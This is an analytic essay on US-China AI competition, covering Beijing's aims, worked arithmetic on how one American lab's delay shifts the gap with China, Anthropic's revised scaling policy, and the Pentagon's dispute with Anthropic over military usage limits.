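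Beijing may also have distrusted the chips, or counted on its companies to rent computing power abroad. The American rule of November 2026 makes renting harder. If Beijing now lets the chips in Hong Kong through quickly, that will be a sign it cares more about computing power than its earlier behavior suggested.

### Companies that do want AGI

Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that the company's goal was AGI and that its problem was the embargo on advanced chips, not money. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, said at a company conference in September 2025 that AGI was certain to come and was only a step toward superintelligence. Zhipu, which grew out of Tsinghua University, describes its mission as teaching machines to think like humans.

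Such statements also attract investors and engineers, and people who work on the models can be less confident. In January 2026 Lin Junyang, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at no more than 20%. He said serving customers used most of his team's computing power.

Chinese companies can race without direction from the state, so an American lab can fear DeepSeek whatever it believes about the Politburo. But without state help, DeepSeek has only the chips it can get for itself. Beijing could change that by pooling the country's computing power. Suppose the United States has five times China's compute, the lower of the estimates, and five American labs share it equally. A single Chinese lab with all of China's chips would match any one of them. If the United States has 16 times as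 much, each American lab would still have about three times what the Chinese lab had. Pooling would narrow the gap in either case, and it would be hard to hide because it would take chips away from companies that use them to serve customers.

### How to tell the two readings apart

Chan thinks Beijing wants to use AI across the economy. Others think that published plans understate secret work or that policy could change quickly. The table lists what we would expect to see under each aim.

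| | If Beijing wants to put AI to use | If Beijing wants AGI first | So far |
|---|---|---|---|
| State money | Spread over robots, factories and services | Concentrated on training a few very large models | Mostly spread, with a concentrated effort in chips |
| Computing power | Divided among companies | Pooled for one or two labs | Divided, with limits on American imports |
| Publication | Companies release models to win users | The best models and methods become secret | Many top models are open-weight, but officials have warned leading researchers against travel to the United States |

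Publication is the weakest of these tests, because a company that is behind can win users by releasing weights and might do so until it caught up, even if it meant to race. Rendall and colleagues add that neither country yet has the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also think Washington's repeated loosening of chip controls shows that the United States hasn't consistently acted as if it were racing. Some of what looks like Chinese restraint may therefore be the ordinary inconsistency of governments.

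A secret program is harder to dismiss. American intelligence found no sign of the "AGI Manhattan Project" that Altman described in 2017, but that is weak evidence about 2026. A secret program would still need many chips, a large power supply and some of China's best engineers. It would leave China's private labs short of chips, which they are, but American export controls already explain the shortage.

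The history of China's chip program shows that policy can change quickly when Beijing feels threatened, but that results take years. More than three years after the US export controls of October 2022, China's main bottleneck was still its capacity to make advanced chips. If Beijing decided in 2027 to race to AGI, it would face the same shortage, and the fastest way around it would be to pool the chips it had.

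### Talks with Washington

In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a global organization for AI cooperation and warned that the technology could become an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. His proposal and warning are weak evidence about whether China is racing to build AGI, because a country that is behind has reason to want global rules either way.

The current dialogue with the United States began in September 2026 as part of trade negotiations in New York, where Vice Premier He Lifeng and Bessent led the first exchange on AI (CCTV News, *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, 2026). When Xi visited Washington that month, he and Trump agreed to hold the next round in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026). The White House calls these talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue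 amid AI tensions*, 2026). "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred term for AI in general, so the name doesn't mean that the talks are about AGI.

The social media account 玉渊谭天, which is linked to China's state broadcaster, described possible aims for the November AI talks between China and the US in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. The two countries would agree on what counts as a major risk or a serious loss of control, which incidents to report, how fast, and what follows if a country fails to report one. Bessent expected a lighter agenda, in which the two sides would exchange methods for testing models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

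Neither list includes a limit on how capable models may become. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead. The talks therefore don't show whether Beijing would accept such a limit.

An AI incident channel between the US and China could test Beijing's concern for safety, which is a narrower question than whether it is racing to build AGI. Paul Triolo, a China specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to require their own companies to report serious incidents. If Beijing then told Washington that a Chinese lab had lost control of a model, that would be better evidence of its concern than a statement of principle, because it would be admitting a weakness to its main rival.

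Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after Washington announced its rule on renting chips, which China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed. Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had gone further and agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement after the talks included this. Volný's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems. Xi had already agreed with Joe Biden in November 2024 that humans must make decisions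 about using nuclear weapons.

It is unclear whether the round of US-China AI talks due by November took place. Both governments had confirmed a session for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* (2026), a report in Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

American specialists expect little more than this. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most the relationship allows, because China is close enough to the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him freer to talk. But *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, reports that Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

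### Misuse without a race

Even if China's government is not racing to build AGI, it could misuse a Chinese company's lead. If Alibaba or DeepSeek built the most powerful model for its own reasons, the Communist Party could still demand to use it. China's 2017 intelligence law obliges organizations to support the state's intelligence work.

The Chinese government's record with weaker technology gives good reason for concern about how it would use a lead in AI. In 2019 the US Commerce Department restricted exports to eight Chinese technology companies, including SenseTime and Hikvision, over the surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. That surveillance required neither AGI nor a lead over the United States. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, says China's military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries, but this is less telling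 evidence because armed forces elsewhere want the same thing.

The evidence for misuse is thus much stronger than the evidence for a state race to AGI, and it supports different steps. Fear of misuse is a reason to keep the best chips out of China and protect model weights from theft, even if Beijing has no interest in AGI. On its own, it is a weaker reason to speed up, because speeding up helps only if a Chinese developer would otherwise pull ahead. Chinese companies might, but with the chips they have been able to get, they have usually stayed months behind.

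Beijing's aims also affect the chances of a deal. A government that mainly wants AI in its factories and hospitals would give up less by accepting a limit on the most capable models than one that was racing to build them. But if Salib is right, even a government focused on factories and hospitals would refuse a limit that kept China permanently in second place.

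## Whether one lab's decision changes the gap

A company that cites China has to show that its own choice would change the gap between the two countries, even if Chinese labs are close behind and Beijing would misuse a lead. This is premise 4 of the China argument, and simple arithmetic shows when it holds.

Suppose the leading American lab delays its next model by *d* months, and its nearest American rival is *e* months behind. The leader then reaches its planned level *d* months late, and the rival reaches that level *e* months after the leader's original date. The American frontier advances when the first of them gets there, so it slips by the smaller of *d* and *e*.

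Chinese labs lose something too, because they learn from American models. Let *k* be the share of their progress that follows the American frontier through copying. When the frontier slips by a month, Chinese labs fall *k* months behind where they would have been, and the gap narrows by the rest:

narrowing of the gap = (1 − *k*) × the smaller of *d* and *e*

If the leading American lab delays by six weeks (*d* = 1.5), its American rival is one month behind (*e* = 1), and Chinese labs get half their progress from copying (*k* = 0.5), the American frontier slips by one month. Chinese labs lose half a month of progress, so the gap with China narrows by half a month. The leading lab goes from one month ahead of its rival to half a month behind, a change of 1.5 months. It therefore loses three times as much ground to its rival as the United States loses to China.

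| Who delays | American frontier slips by | Gap with China narrows by |
|---|---|---|
| The leader, for 1.5 months, with a rival 1 month behind | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| The leader, for 1.5 months, with a rival 3 months behind | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |
| The leader, for 2 years, with a rival 1 month behind | 1 month | 0.5 months |
| A lab that is not in the lead | 0 | 0 |
| All American labs, for 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 0.75 months |

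All these values are illustrative. The delay of 1.5 months is close to the six weeks or more that Anthropic announced for its next model. The only evidence for *e* is Amodei's remark, in WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Nobody has measured *k*. The estimate that distillation halves the gap describes how much closer copying has brought Chinese labs, not how much they would slow down if American labs did. If *k* were 0, the gap in the worked example would narrow by a full month, and if it were 1, the gap would not change. The gap is the best-measured quantity. Epoch's average is seven months, so half a month is about 7% of it.

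A lab behind the leader affects the gap only if the leader stops. The frontier then slips to the nearest rival's level, so it slips further if that rival has fallen further behind.

The arithmetic is different for a lab that speeds up, because only progress beyond the current leader moves the frontier. If the leader gains 1.5 months, the frontier moves 1.5 months, and with *k* at 0.5 the gap widens by 0.75 months. If a lab that starts a month behind gains the same amount, the frontier moves only half a month, and the gap widens by 0.25 months. A company that cites China while it trails other American labs is therefore mostly competing with those labs.

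### How much a postponed training run delays

The announced delay probably overstates *d*. Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project estimate that postponing pretraining by six weeks, while other research continues, delays dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. They think this estimate is slightly too low. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei concedes in his notes that continuing smaller-scale research will offset some of the delay, though by no means all of it. If the frontier is delayed by three days and *k* is 0.5, China gains a day and a half.

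Anthropic's rule against using a new model for capabilities research in its first 14 days could matter more, because it applies again to each model that advances the frontier. Lifland expects that following it throughout the period when AI takes over AI research would delay full automation of that research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, calculate that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. They use the AI Futures Project's own model of AI progress, so their result doesn't independently confirm Lifland's.

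The wait of 60 to 90 days that Amodei wants Congress to impose would bind every American lab, so no American rival could make up for the lost time. Lifland projects that it would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. With *k* at 0.5, the gap would narrow by one month at the first milestone and by 1.75 to 2.5 months at the second. The largest reduction would be more than a third of a seven-month lead. A law would therefore reduce the American lead more than one lab's restraint would, but it would also allow more time for safety work.

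The same arithmetic gives a rough limit on how long all American labs could halt completely before Chinese labs caught up. If Chinese labs advanced at half speed during the halt, they would close a seven-month gap in 14 months. If they kept up their full speed, perhaps because they could still learn from work already published, they would close it in seven.

### Google's releases during Anthropic's delay

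Google kept releasing models in the weeks around Anthropic's postponement, and it says the latest, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on Artificial Analysis' index of coding agents, according to Freedom Bunker. Logan Kilpatrick of Google had said in September that the company was "seeing all these early signs of recursive self-improvement".

Google almost certainly trained these models before November, when Anthropic had meant to begin its own run, so they don't show that Google sped up in response to Anthropic's delay. They do suggest that *e* was small, perhaps zero in coding. If Google was level with Anthropic, the delay didn't change the American frontier or weaken the United States' position against China, even if it hurt Anthropic. But a company's claim about its rank on one index is weak evidence, and releases can give a misleading picture of which lab is ahead because labs use their best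 models internally before they sell them.

Neither Anthropic nor its critics will be able to show from scores on Epoch's index that the delay changed the gap with China. Half a month of progress is worth about 0.6 points on the index, less than the one-point difference that Epoch ignores.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A lab that delays may lose staff and customers. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and cost revenue. In October, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". He was defending Anthropic's record, and nobody outside the company can check his estimate.

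These losses fall mainly on the company. An engineer who leaves Anthropic for OpenAI still works on American AI, and a customer who switches to Gemini still pays an American company. The United States would lose ground to China only if customers turned to Chinese models, or if the delayed lab had been doing work that no American competitor could take over. Holding back Mythos may not have helped Chinese labs, because they couldn't distill a model that Anthropic hadn't released.

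The arithmetic also holds only if a rival can reach the leader's level without the leader's help. But American labs learn from each other too. Arbel and Tokson note that Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and that OpenAI used it to overtake Google. If Google now relies partly on Anthropic's example, it would need longer than *e* months to take Anthropic's place, and the frontier would be set back further.

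Other labs might slow down too. Hours after Amodei's November essay, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, UA.News reports. The proposal does not commit OpenAI to postponing a training run. Others might speed up. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, his defense of the new safety policy he worked on at Anthropic, Karnofsky (2026) thinks some companies close to the frontier, which he doesn't name, would see one lab's pause as "an opportunity rather than a warning".

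One lab can also influence the rules for all labs. In 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* counts 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, which served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act. Karnofsky explains that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. If one lab's waiting period became law, its effect would no longer be limited by how close the next lab is. Amodei admits in a footnote that a lab that isn't in the lead can still pull others toward better practices, though with less force, and thezvi takes this as a reason not to race for the lead.

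A delay could preserve more of the American lead than it loses if it gives a lab time to protect its model weights better. Suppose theft of a lab's newest model would wipe out six months of the lead. A delay that lowered the chance of theft by ten percentage points would save 0.6 months on average, slightly more than the half month lost in the worked example. With these invented numbers, a small improvement in security is enough to make up for the delay. UA.News reports that Anthropic has moved its training of sensitive models to isolated computing clusters and fixed more than 18,000 internal vulnerabilities. It does not say how much this lowered the chance of theft.

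Pushing the frontier forward also gives followers more to copy. Arbel and Tokson argue that a leader who accelerates often brings its competitors closer. OpenAI kept its methods for o1 mostly secret, but other labs learned from its release that the approach worked, and they redirected their efforts toward it. In the formula, a faster leader narrows the gap only if *k* is greater than 1, meaning that each month the leader gains moves the follower forward by more than a month. DeepSeek's four-month response to o1 shows that copying can be quick, but not that *k* is that high. Arbel and Tokson's evidence supports a weaker conclusion, that speeding up gains much less of a lead than the leader expects.

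### The promise Anthropic dropped

In its original Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. It removed that promise in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic wrote that the risk from AI depends on all developers, so if one paused while others continued without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It added that responsible developers would lose their ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

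Anthropic doesn't mention China in the policy's introduction or in its announcement of the change. Its reasoning applies equally to Google, xAI and DeepSeek. Anthropic conceded that the situation it described "has not yet arisen", so it was relying on a forecast.

In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) also gives as reasons that tests often can't show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold, that the political climate had turned against regulation, and that the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company. A RAND report had judged the highest standard of security for model weights "currently not possible". Anthropic dropped the promise when it might soon have had to keep it. Karnofsky says its leaders saw a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant thresholds within two years, and he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then except a pause, potentially of years,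 or something with a similar effect.

A two-year pause by Anthropic alone, with a rival one to three months behind, would delay the American frontier by only one to three months. This supports Anthropic's safety argument, because Anthropic would sacrifice two years to gain the world very little time. But it weakens any argument that the pause would give China the lead. With *k* at 0.5, the gap would narrow by 0.5 to 1.5 months.

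Anthropic replaced its old promise with commitments that depend on its competitors. They concern "highly capable" models, which for now means models that can compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clear evidence shows that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
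- If strong evidence shows that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, has contained the risk, Anthropic will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good.

Anthropic does not promise to delay if its competitors are close and careless. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still had an appendix on competitors when it took effect in July.

Anthropic has thus promised to delay for the sake of safety when *e* is large, which is when a delay would gain the most time but also use up the most of any American lead over China. Someone whose main concern was that lead would make the opposite promise. The condition fits the view that a lead is worth having because a lab can use it for safety, which Amodei has held since at least 2025. The condition may never be met, though. The evaluation nonprofit METR estimated in the autumn that Anthropic was improving its models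 at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WPXI reports, so a "highly capable" model may not be far off. But with Google releasing four models in about a month, Anthropic would struggle to find clear evidence that no competitor was close.

Critics dispute that the old promise was as flexible as Karnofsky suggests. He says a voluntary pause was never a central goal, and that METR's original proposal for such policies included an escape clause in case other companies rushed ahead. A commenter on his post replies that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast. He argues that if Anthropic had meant the promise to depend on other companies making similar ones, it could have written that. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi also treats the change as an abandonment of commitments. The critics have the stronger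 argument here, since Anthropic itself describes the earlier commitment as one it made "without regard to whether other frontier AI developers would do the same".

### If we do not, others will

A lab can excuse building something dangerous by claiming that other labs would build it anyway. The same lab may also say that it is needed for the United States to stay ahead of China. These claims are in tension. If rivals would quickly take the lab's place, the country can do without it, and if they wouldn't, the lab's restraint would delay the danger and it loses the excuse.

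In the worked example, the leading lab delays by 1.5 months and its rival makes up a third of that, so the frontier is delayed by one month. The lab can say that the rival would offset some of its delay and that its own decision has some effect on the frontier, but it can't claim both in full.

How much of a delay rivals offset depends heavily on its length. If the closest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay by the leading lab holds back the frontier for the full six weeks, while a two-year pause holds it back for only three months, because the rival then catches up. A lab can therefore say consistently that others would replace it during a long pause but not during a short one. This fits what Anthropic did in 2026, when it gave up its promise of an open-ended pause in February and announced a unilateral six-week delay in November. Dropping the promise left it free to pause by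 choice, and Karnofsky's stated objection was to committing the company in advance.

Anthropic can also claim that its caution makes it indispensable, whatever its speed. On this view, dangerous AI will arrive at about the same time whether or not Anthropic helps to build it, and it will be safer if careful labs are involved. The claim is coherent, but it has little to do with the gap between the United States and China, because the less careful labs that would lead if Anthropic dropped back are mostly American. It also depends on Anthropic staying careful. Another commenter on Karnofsky's post notes that caution describes how a lab behaves, so a lab that matches an incautious rival's speed can't keep calling itself cautious. If thezvi is right that Anthropic draws others into the race by trying to lead, some of the competition it cites as a reason not to pause may be a response to Anthropic.

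Anthropic calls part of this reasoning "marginal risk analysis", the argument that its systems add relatively little risk when other companies' systems pose risks anyway. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must explicitly approve it, as well as the chief executive. This check is useful because any lab can make the argument. If five labs each justify continuing by pointing to the other four, each may be right that stopping alone would change little, even though the five could delay the frontier by stopping together.

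A company that says others would go ahead anyway should, to be consistent, seek a rule that binds them. If it opposes a rule that would stop them, it helps make its excuse true. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no single company can slow down without regulators. In its new policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must show that their systems are safe and whether their arguments are good enough.

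Sometimes another lab replaces the one that refused almost immediately. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon cut back its use of Claude. Hours later OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios.

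## Military work

Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses, so the company could not have replaced Anthropic at the Pentagon. Over the next thirteen months, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google all loosened their rules on military work.

| Company | Old rule | New rule | Work that followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No military use | January 2024: military use allowed, but no weapons development or harm to people | Counter-drone partnership with Anduril, December 2024; Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, June 2025 |
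| Anthropic | One usage policy for all customers | June 2024: exceptions for selected government agencies, such as foreign intelligence analysis | Claude on classified networks through Palantir, from November 2024; Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025 |
| Meta | No military use of its Llama models | November 2024: exception for US defense agencies and their contractors | Scale AI's Defense Llama, November 2024; headsets for soldiers with Anduril, announced May 2025 |
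| Google | No weapons, and no surveillance that violates international norms (2018) | February 2025: human oversight, and benefits that outweigh the risks | Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, July 2025; Gemini on the Pentagon's staff AI platform, December 2025 |

### Which companies cited China

OpenAI rewrote its policy without announcing the change, and The Intercept noticed. The company then said, without citing China or democracy, that it had wanted simpler rules and that people took the old ban to forbid useful projects such as the cybersecurity tools it was building with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

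Those reasons came later, as the work grew. In October 2024 OpenAI said in a statement on national security that democracies should lead in AI. In December it partnered with Anduril, which makes drones and other weapons, to improve defenses against drones, and their announcement described an accelerating race between the United States and China. There was good reason for the project even without China, since an Iran-backed militia had killed three American soldiers in Jordan with a drone that January. When OpenAI announced its Pentagon contract in June 2025, it talked about health care for service members, data on purchasing, and cyber defense.

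Meta cited China most directly. On 1 November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them at institutes under the army's Academy of Military Science, had built a military chatbot on an early Llama model. Three days later Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, opened Llama to American defense agencies and contractors. He wrote that China was racing to develop its own open models and that American ones should prevail. Meta already had more than a dozen partners, including Lockheed Martin, so it had almost certainly begun preparing before the Reuters report.

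The report still shows why the old ban made little sense. The weights were public, so the ban could not stop the Chinese military, while American contractors had to respect the license. Lifting it gave the Pentagon access that the Chinese military already had. The China argument supports this change better than it supports the others, although Meta had helped the Chinese researchers by publishing the weights.

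Google made its 2018 pledge after thousands of employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyze drone footage for the Pentagon. When Hassabis and Manyika dropped the pledge, they wrote that democracies should lead in AI, much as OpenAI had four months earlier. They did not name China or explain why this required Google to drop its promise about weapons. The pledge had allowed plenty of other military work, and since 2022 Google had shared a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $9 billion.

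Anthropic kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance when it made its exceptions in 2024. Its announcements that year stressed responsible use and efficiency in government. Amodei was then arguing for military superiority over autocracies in *Machines of Loving Grace*, so he may well have had China in mind, but the company didn't give competition with China as the reason.

### Any lawful use

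On 9 January 2026 Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race and wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This is premise 6, that the gain outweighs the added risk, but he estimated neither. He referred to "adversaries" without naming China. He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, and to choose models without usage policies that might limit lawful military applications.

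Emil Michael, the under secretary who runs the Pentagon's AI work, had been questioning Anthropic's terms since the previous August. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* reports that he told a podcast he spent three months putting scenarios to the company. In one, the United States has 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and a human operator may be unable to tell what to shoot at. Michael says Anthropic offered an exception for that case and another for a drone swarm. He concluded that exceptions wouldn't work, because he could not predict every use of AI over the next 20 years. Anthropic disputes parts of his account.

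In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic three days to accept its terms. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, published on 26 February, Amodei (2026) refused to give up two exceptions, mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government can legally buy records of Americans' movements and web browsing without a warrant, and he argued that AI could assemble them into a picture of anyone's life. He considered today's AI too unreliable for weapons that select and attack targets without a human, and said the Pentagon had declined his offer of joint research to improve it.

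The next day Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude and gave the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label that lets the Pentagon keep a supplier's products out of its contractors' military work. According to Amodei, the government had never before applied it to an American company. The Pentagon had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to compel companies to supply it. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, because one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

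### OpenAI's agreement

OpenAI announced its agreement to supply classified networks that same evening. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three prohibitions: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The first two are close to Anthropic's. OpenAI said the military needed strong models because "potential adversaries" were adopting AI, and that it wanted to calm the conflict between the Pentagon and the labs. It did not name China. According to 3DTested, about 70 OpenAI employees had signed an open letter in solidarity with Anthropic.

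OpenAI accepted the phrase "all lawful purposes" and relied on other safeguards. The models run only in the cloud, where OpenAI can operate its own filters, and OpenAI staff with security clearances oversee the work. But the wording on weapons is weaker than the prohibition. The contract bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons "in any case where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on such weapons requires appropriate human judgment and senior review but does not ban them.

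OpenAI obtained more on surveillance. On 2 March it added language that prohibits the deliberate tracking of Americans, including with personal data bought from companies, the practice Amodei had objected to. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would need a separate agreement. Axios notes that critics still see broad room for surveillance in the deal, and words such as "deliberate" and "intentionally" do leave some room. Even so, the Pentagon accepted a limit from OpenAI much like one it had punished Anthropic for demanding.

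The content of the limits alone does not easily explain this. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic*, concludes from court-filed emails between Amodei and Michael that the fight was over guardrails, not access. Michael's objection to exceptions suggests that he cared most about who would decide on future uses. OpenAI's contract mostly leaves that decision to the law and the Pentagon's own policies, while Anthropic wanted to keep some say in it.

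### Two courts, two answers

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, and Anthropic challenged the designations in different courts. One law concerns the risk that an "adversary" will compromise a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco permanently blocked the designation under that law. She found it unlawful and held that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for speaking publicly.

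The other law covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage or otherwise manipulate a product. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld that designation by two votes to one. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) reports that the majority was persuaded by Claude's refusal to help researchers at one agency and by Anthropic's objection that an operation under consideration would breach its terms of use. That objection is hard to reconcile with Amodei's statement that the company had never objected to particular operations. The dissenting judge thought the law required malicious intent.

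Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the court's reasoning could reach well beyond AI, for example to a logistics company that won't send its staff into a war zone without protection. It also notes that the court excused the lack of a prior hearing on grounds of urgency, since the war with Iran began within days of the dispute. The urgent threat was Iran, although the Pentagon's public argument had been about China.

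Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October, and the government opposed this on 18 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until it does, the Pentagon can order contractors to remove Claude from military work.

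The administration is divided. In early September a top Pentagon official reaffirmed the exclusion despite comments by Lutnick, the commerce secretary (Curi, 2026, *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments*). Michael defended it again on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading. In Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) he says that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and that the Pentagon does not use Claude for "war activities". His list is longer than Amodei's two exceptions, possibly because the two men are describing different texts. Anthropic's general usage policy bans weapons design, regardless of what the company was willing to put in a Pentagon contract. Anthropic says the exclusion has cost it billions of dollars in business, a figure no court has assessed.

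### Whether fear of China rules out limits

Amodei and Michael both invoke China, Amodei more often. Hours after the designation, he told CBS News that the United States must defend itself from "autocratic adversaries like China and like Russia". In CBS News' *Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*, he also responds to the objection that a country in a race can't have scruples, and gives a different answer for each of the two exceptions.

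Amodei says mass surveillance of Americans does not help the United States catch up with its adversaries. This is persuasive, because surveillance doesn't improve missiles or AI models, and if the danger of Chinese AI is that it would serve repression, copying that repression defeats the purpose of competing with China. A Pentagon official could reply that bulk data might expose Chinese spies. Amodei already accepts AI for lawful counterintelligence, so the disagreement would be about how much data on ordinary Americans that work needs.

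He concedes that adversaries may build autonomous weapons and that the United States may need to keep up. He bases his refusal on the weapons' unreliability and on the fear that one person could command millions of drones with nobody in a position to refuse an order. Neither reason concerns China. If China fielded autonomous weapons that worked, his first reason would be much weaker, and competition with China would be a strong argument against the second. His limit on weapons, which he has presented as temporary, is therefore much weaker than his limit on surveillance.

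Michael's missile scenario is a strong argument for automating missile defense but a weak one for "any lawful use", because by his own account Anthropic had agreed to an exception for missile defense. To justify unrestricted use, he also has to assume that the Pentagon can't negotiate exceptions fast enough as new threats appear. That is a reasonable worry about contracts, but it isn't specific to China, since it would apply equally to a Russian missile.

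OpenAI now says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and Amodei also wants Congress to write rules. Such rules would bind every American supplier, so no lab would lose a contract to a less careful one. They would not bind China, so the hardest part of the problem with autonomous weapons would remain.

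### Which uses need a frontier lab

Premise 5 holds only if the military needs what a frontier lab sells and could not get it more cheaply elsewhere. Whether this is true depends heavily on the use.

The Pentagon's case is strongest for cyber operations. In May, while his department was excluding Anthropic, Michael described Mythos, the company's model for finding software vulnerabilities, as "a separate national security moment" that the whole government was handling. The label mattered less where one lab had a capability that others lacked.

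Intelligence analysis and planning also benefit from the best models, but several labs can supply them. Fortune (2026) reports that until recently Claude was the only model the Pentagon had authorized for classified settings, and that Michael was alarmed that the military depended so heavily on one supplier. Officers told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months or longer. Amodei has an interest in repeating this, but the military did keep using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed. By early March, Michael said, Google, OpenAI and xAI had all accepted the Pentagon's terms, though some still had to prepare their systems for classified work. The Pentagon therefore needed a frontier lab, and for a few months that lab had to be Anthropic. This dependence was a good reason to add suppliers, but the Pentagon could have done so without blacklisting Anthropic.

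How quickly the Pentagon must adopt new models depends on how far Chinese models trail American ones. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release. If the best Chinese models trail by seven months and the Chinese military fields them immediately, the Pentagon would keep six months of the lead by fielding new American models a month after release, but would fall five months behind if it took a year. Competition with China is therefore a good reason for the 30-day rule, and the rule can work without any lab dropping a restriction.

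The military needs frontier labs least for administrative work. Hegseth wants to give AI to three million military and civilian staff, and open-weight models like Llama, which the Pentagon can run without anyone's permission, can do much of their work, such as drafting and summarizing.

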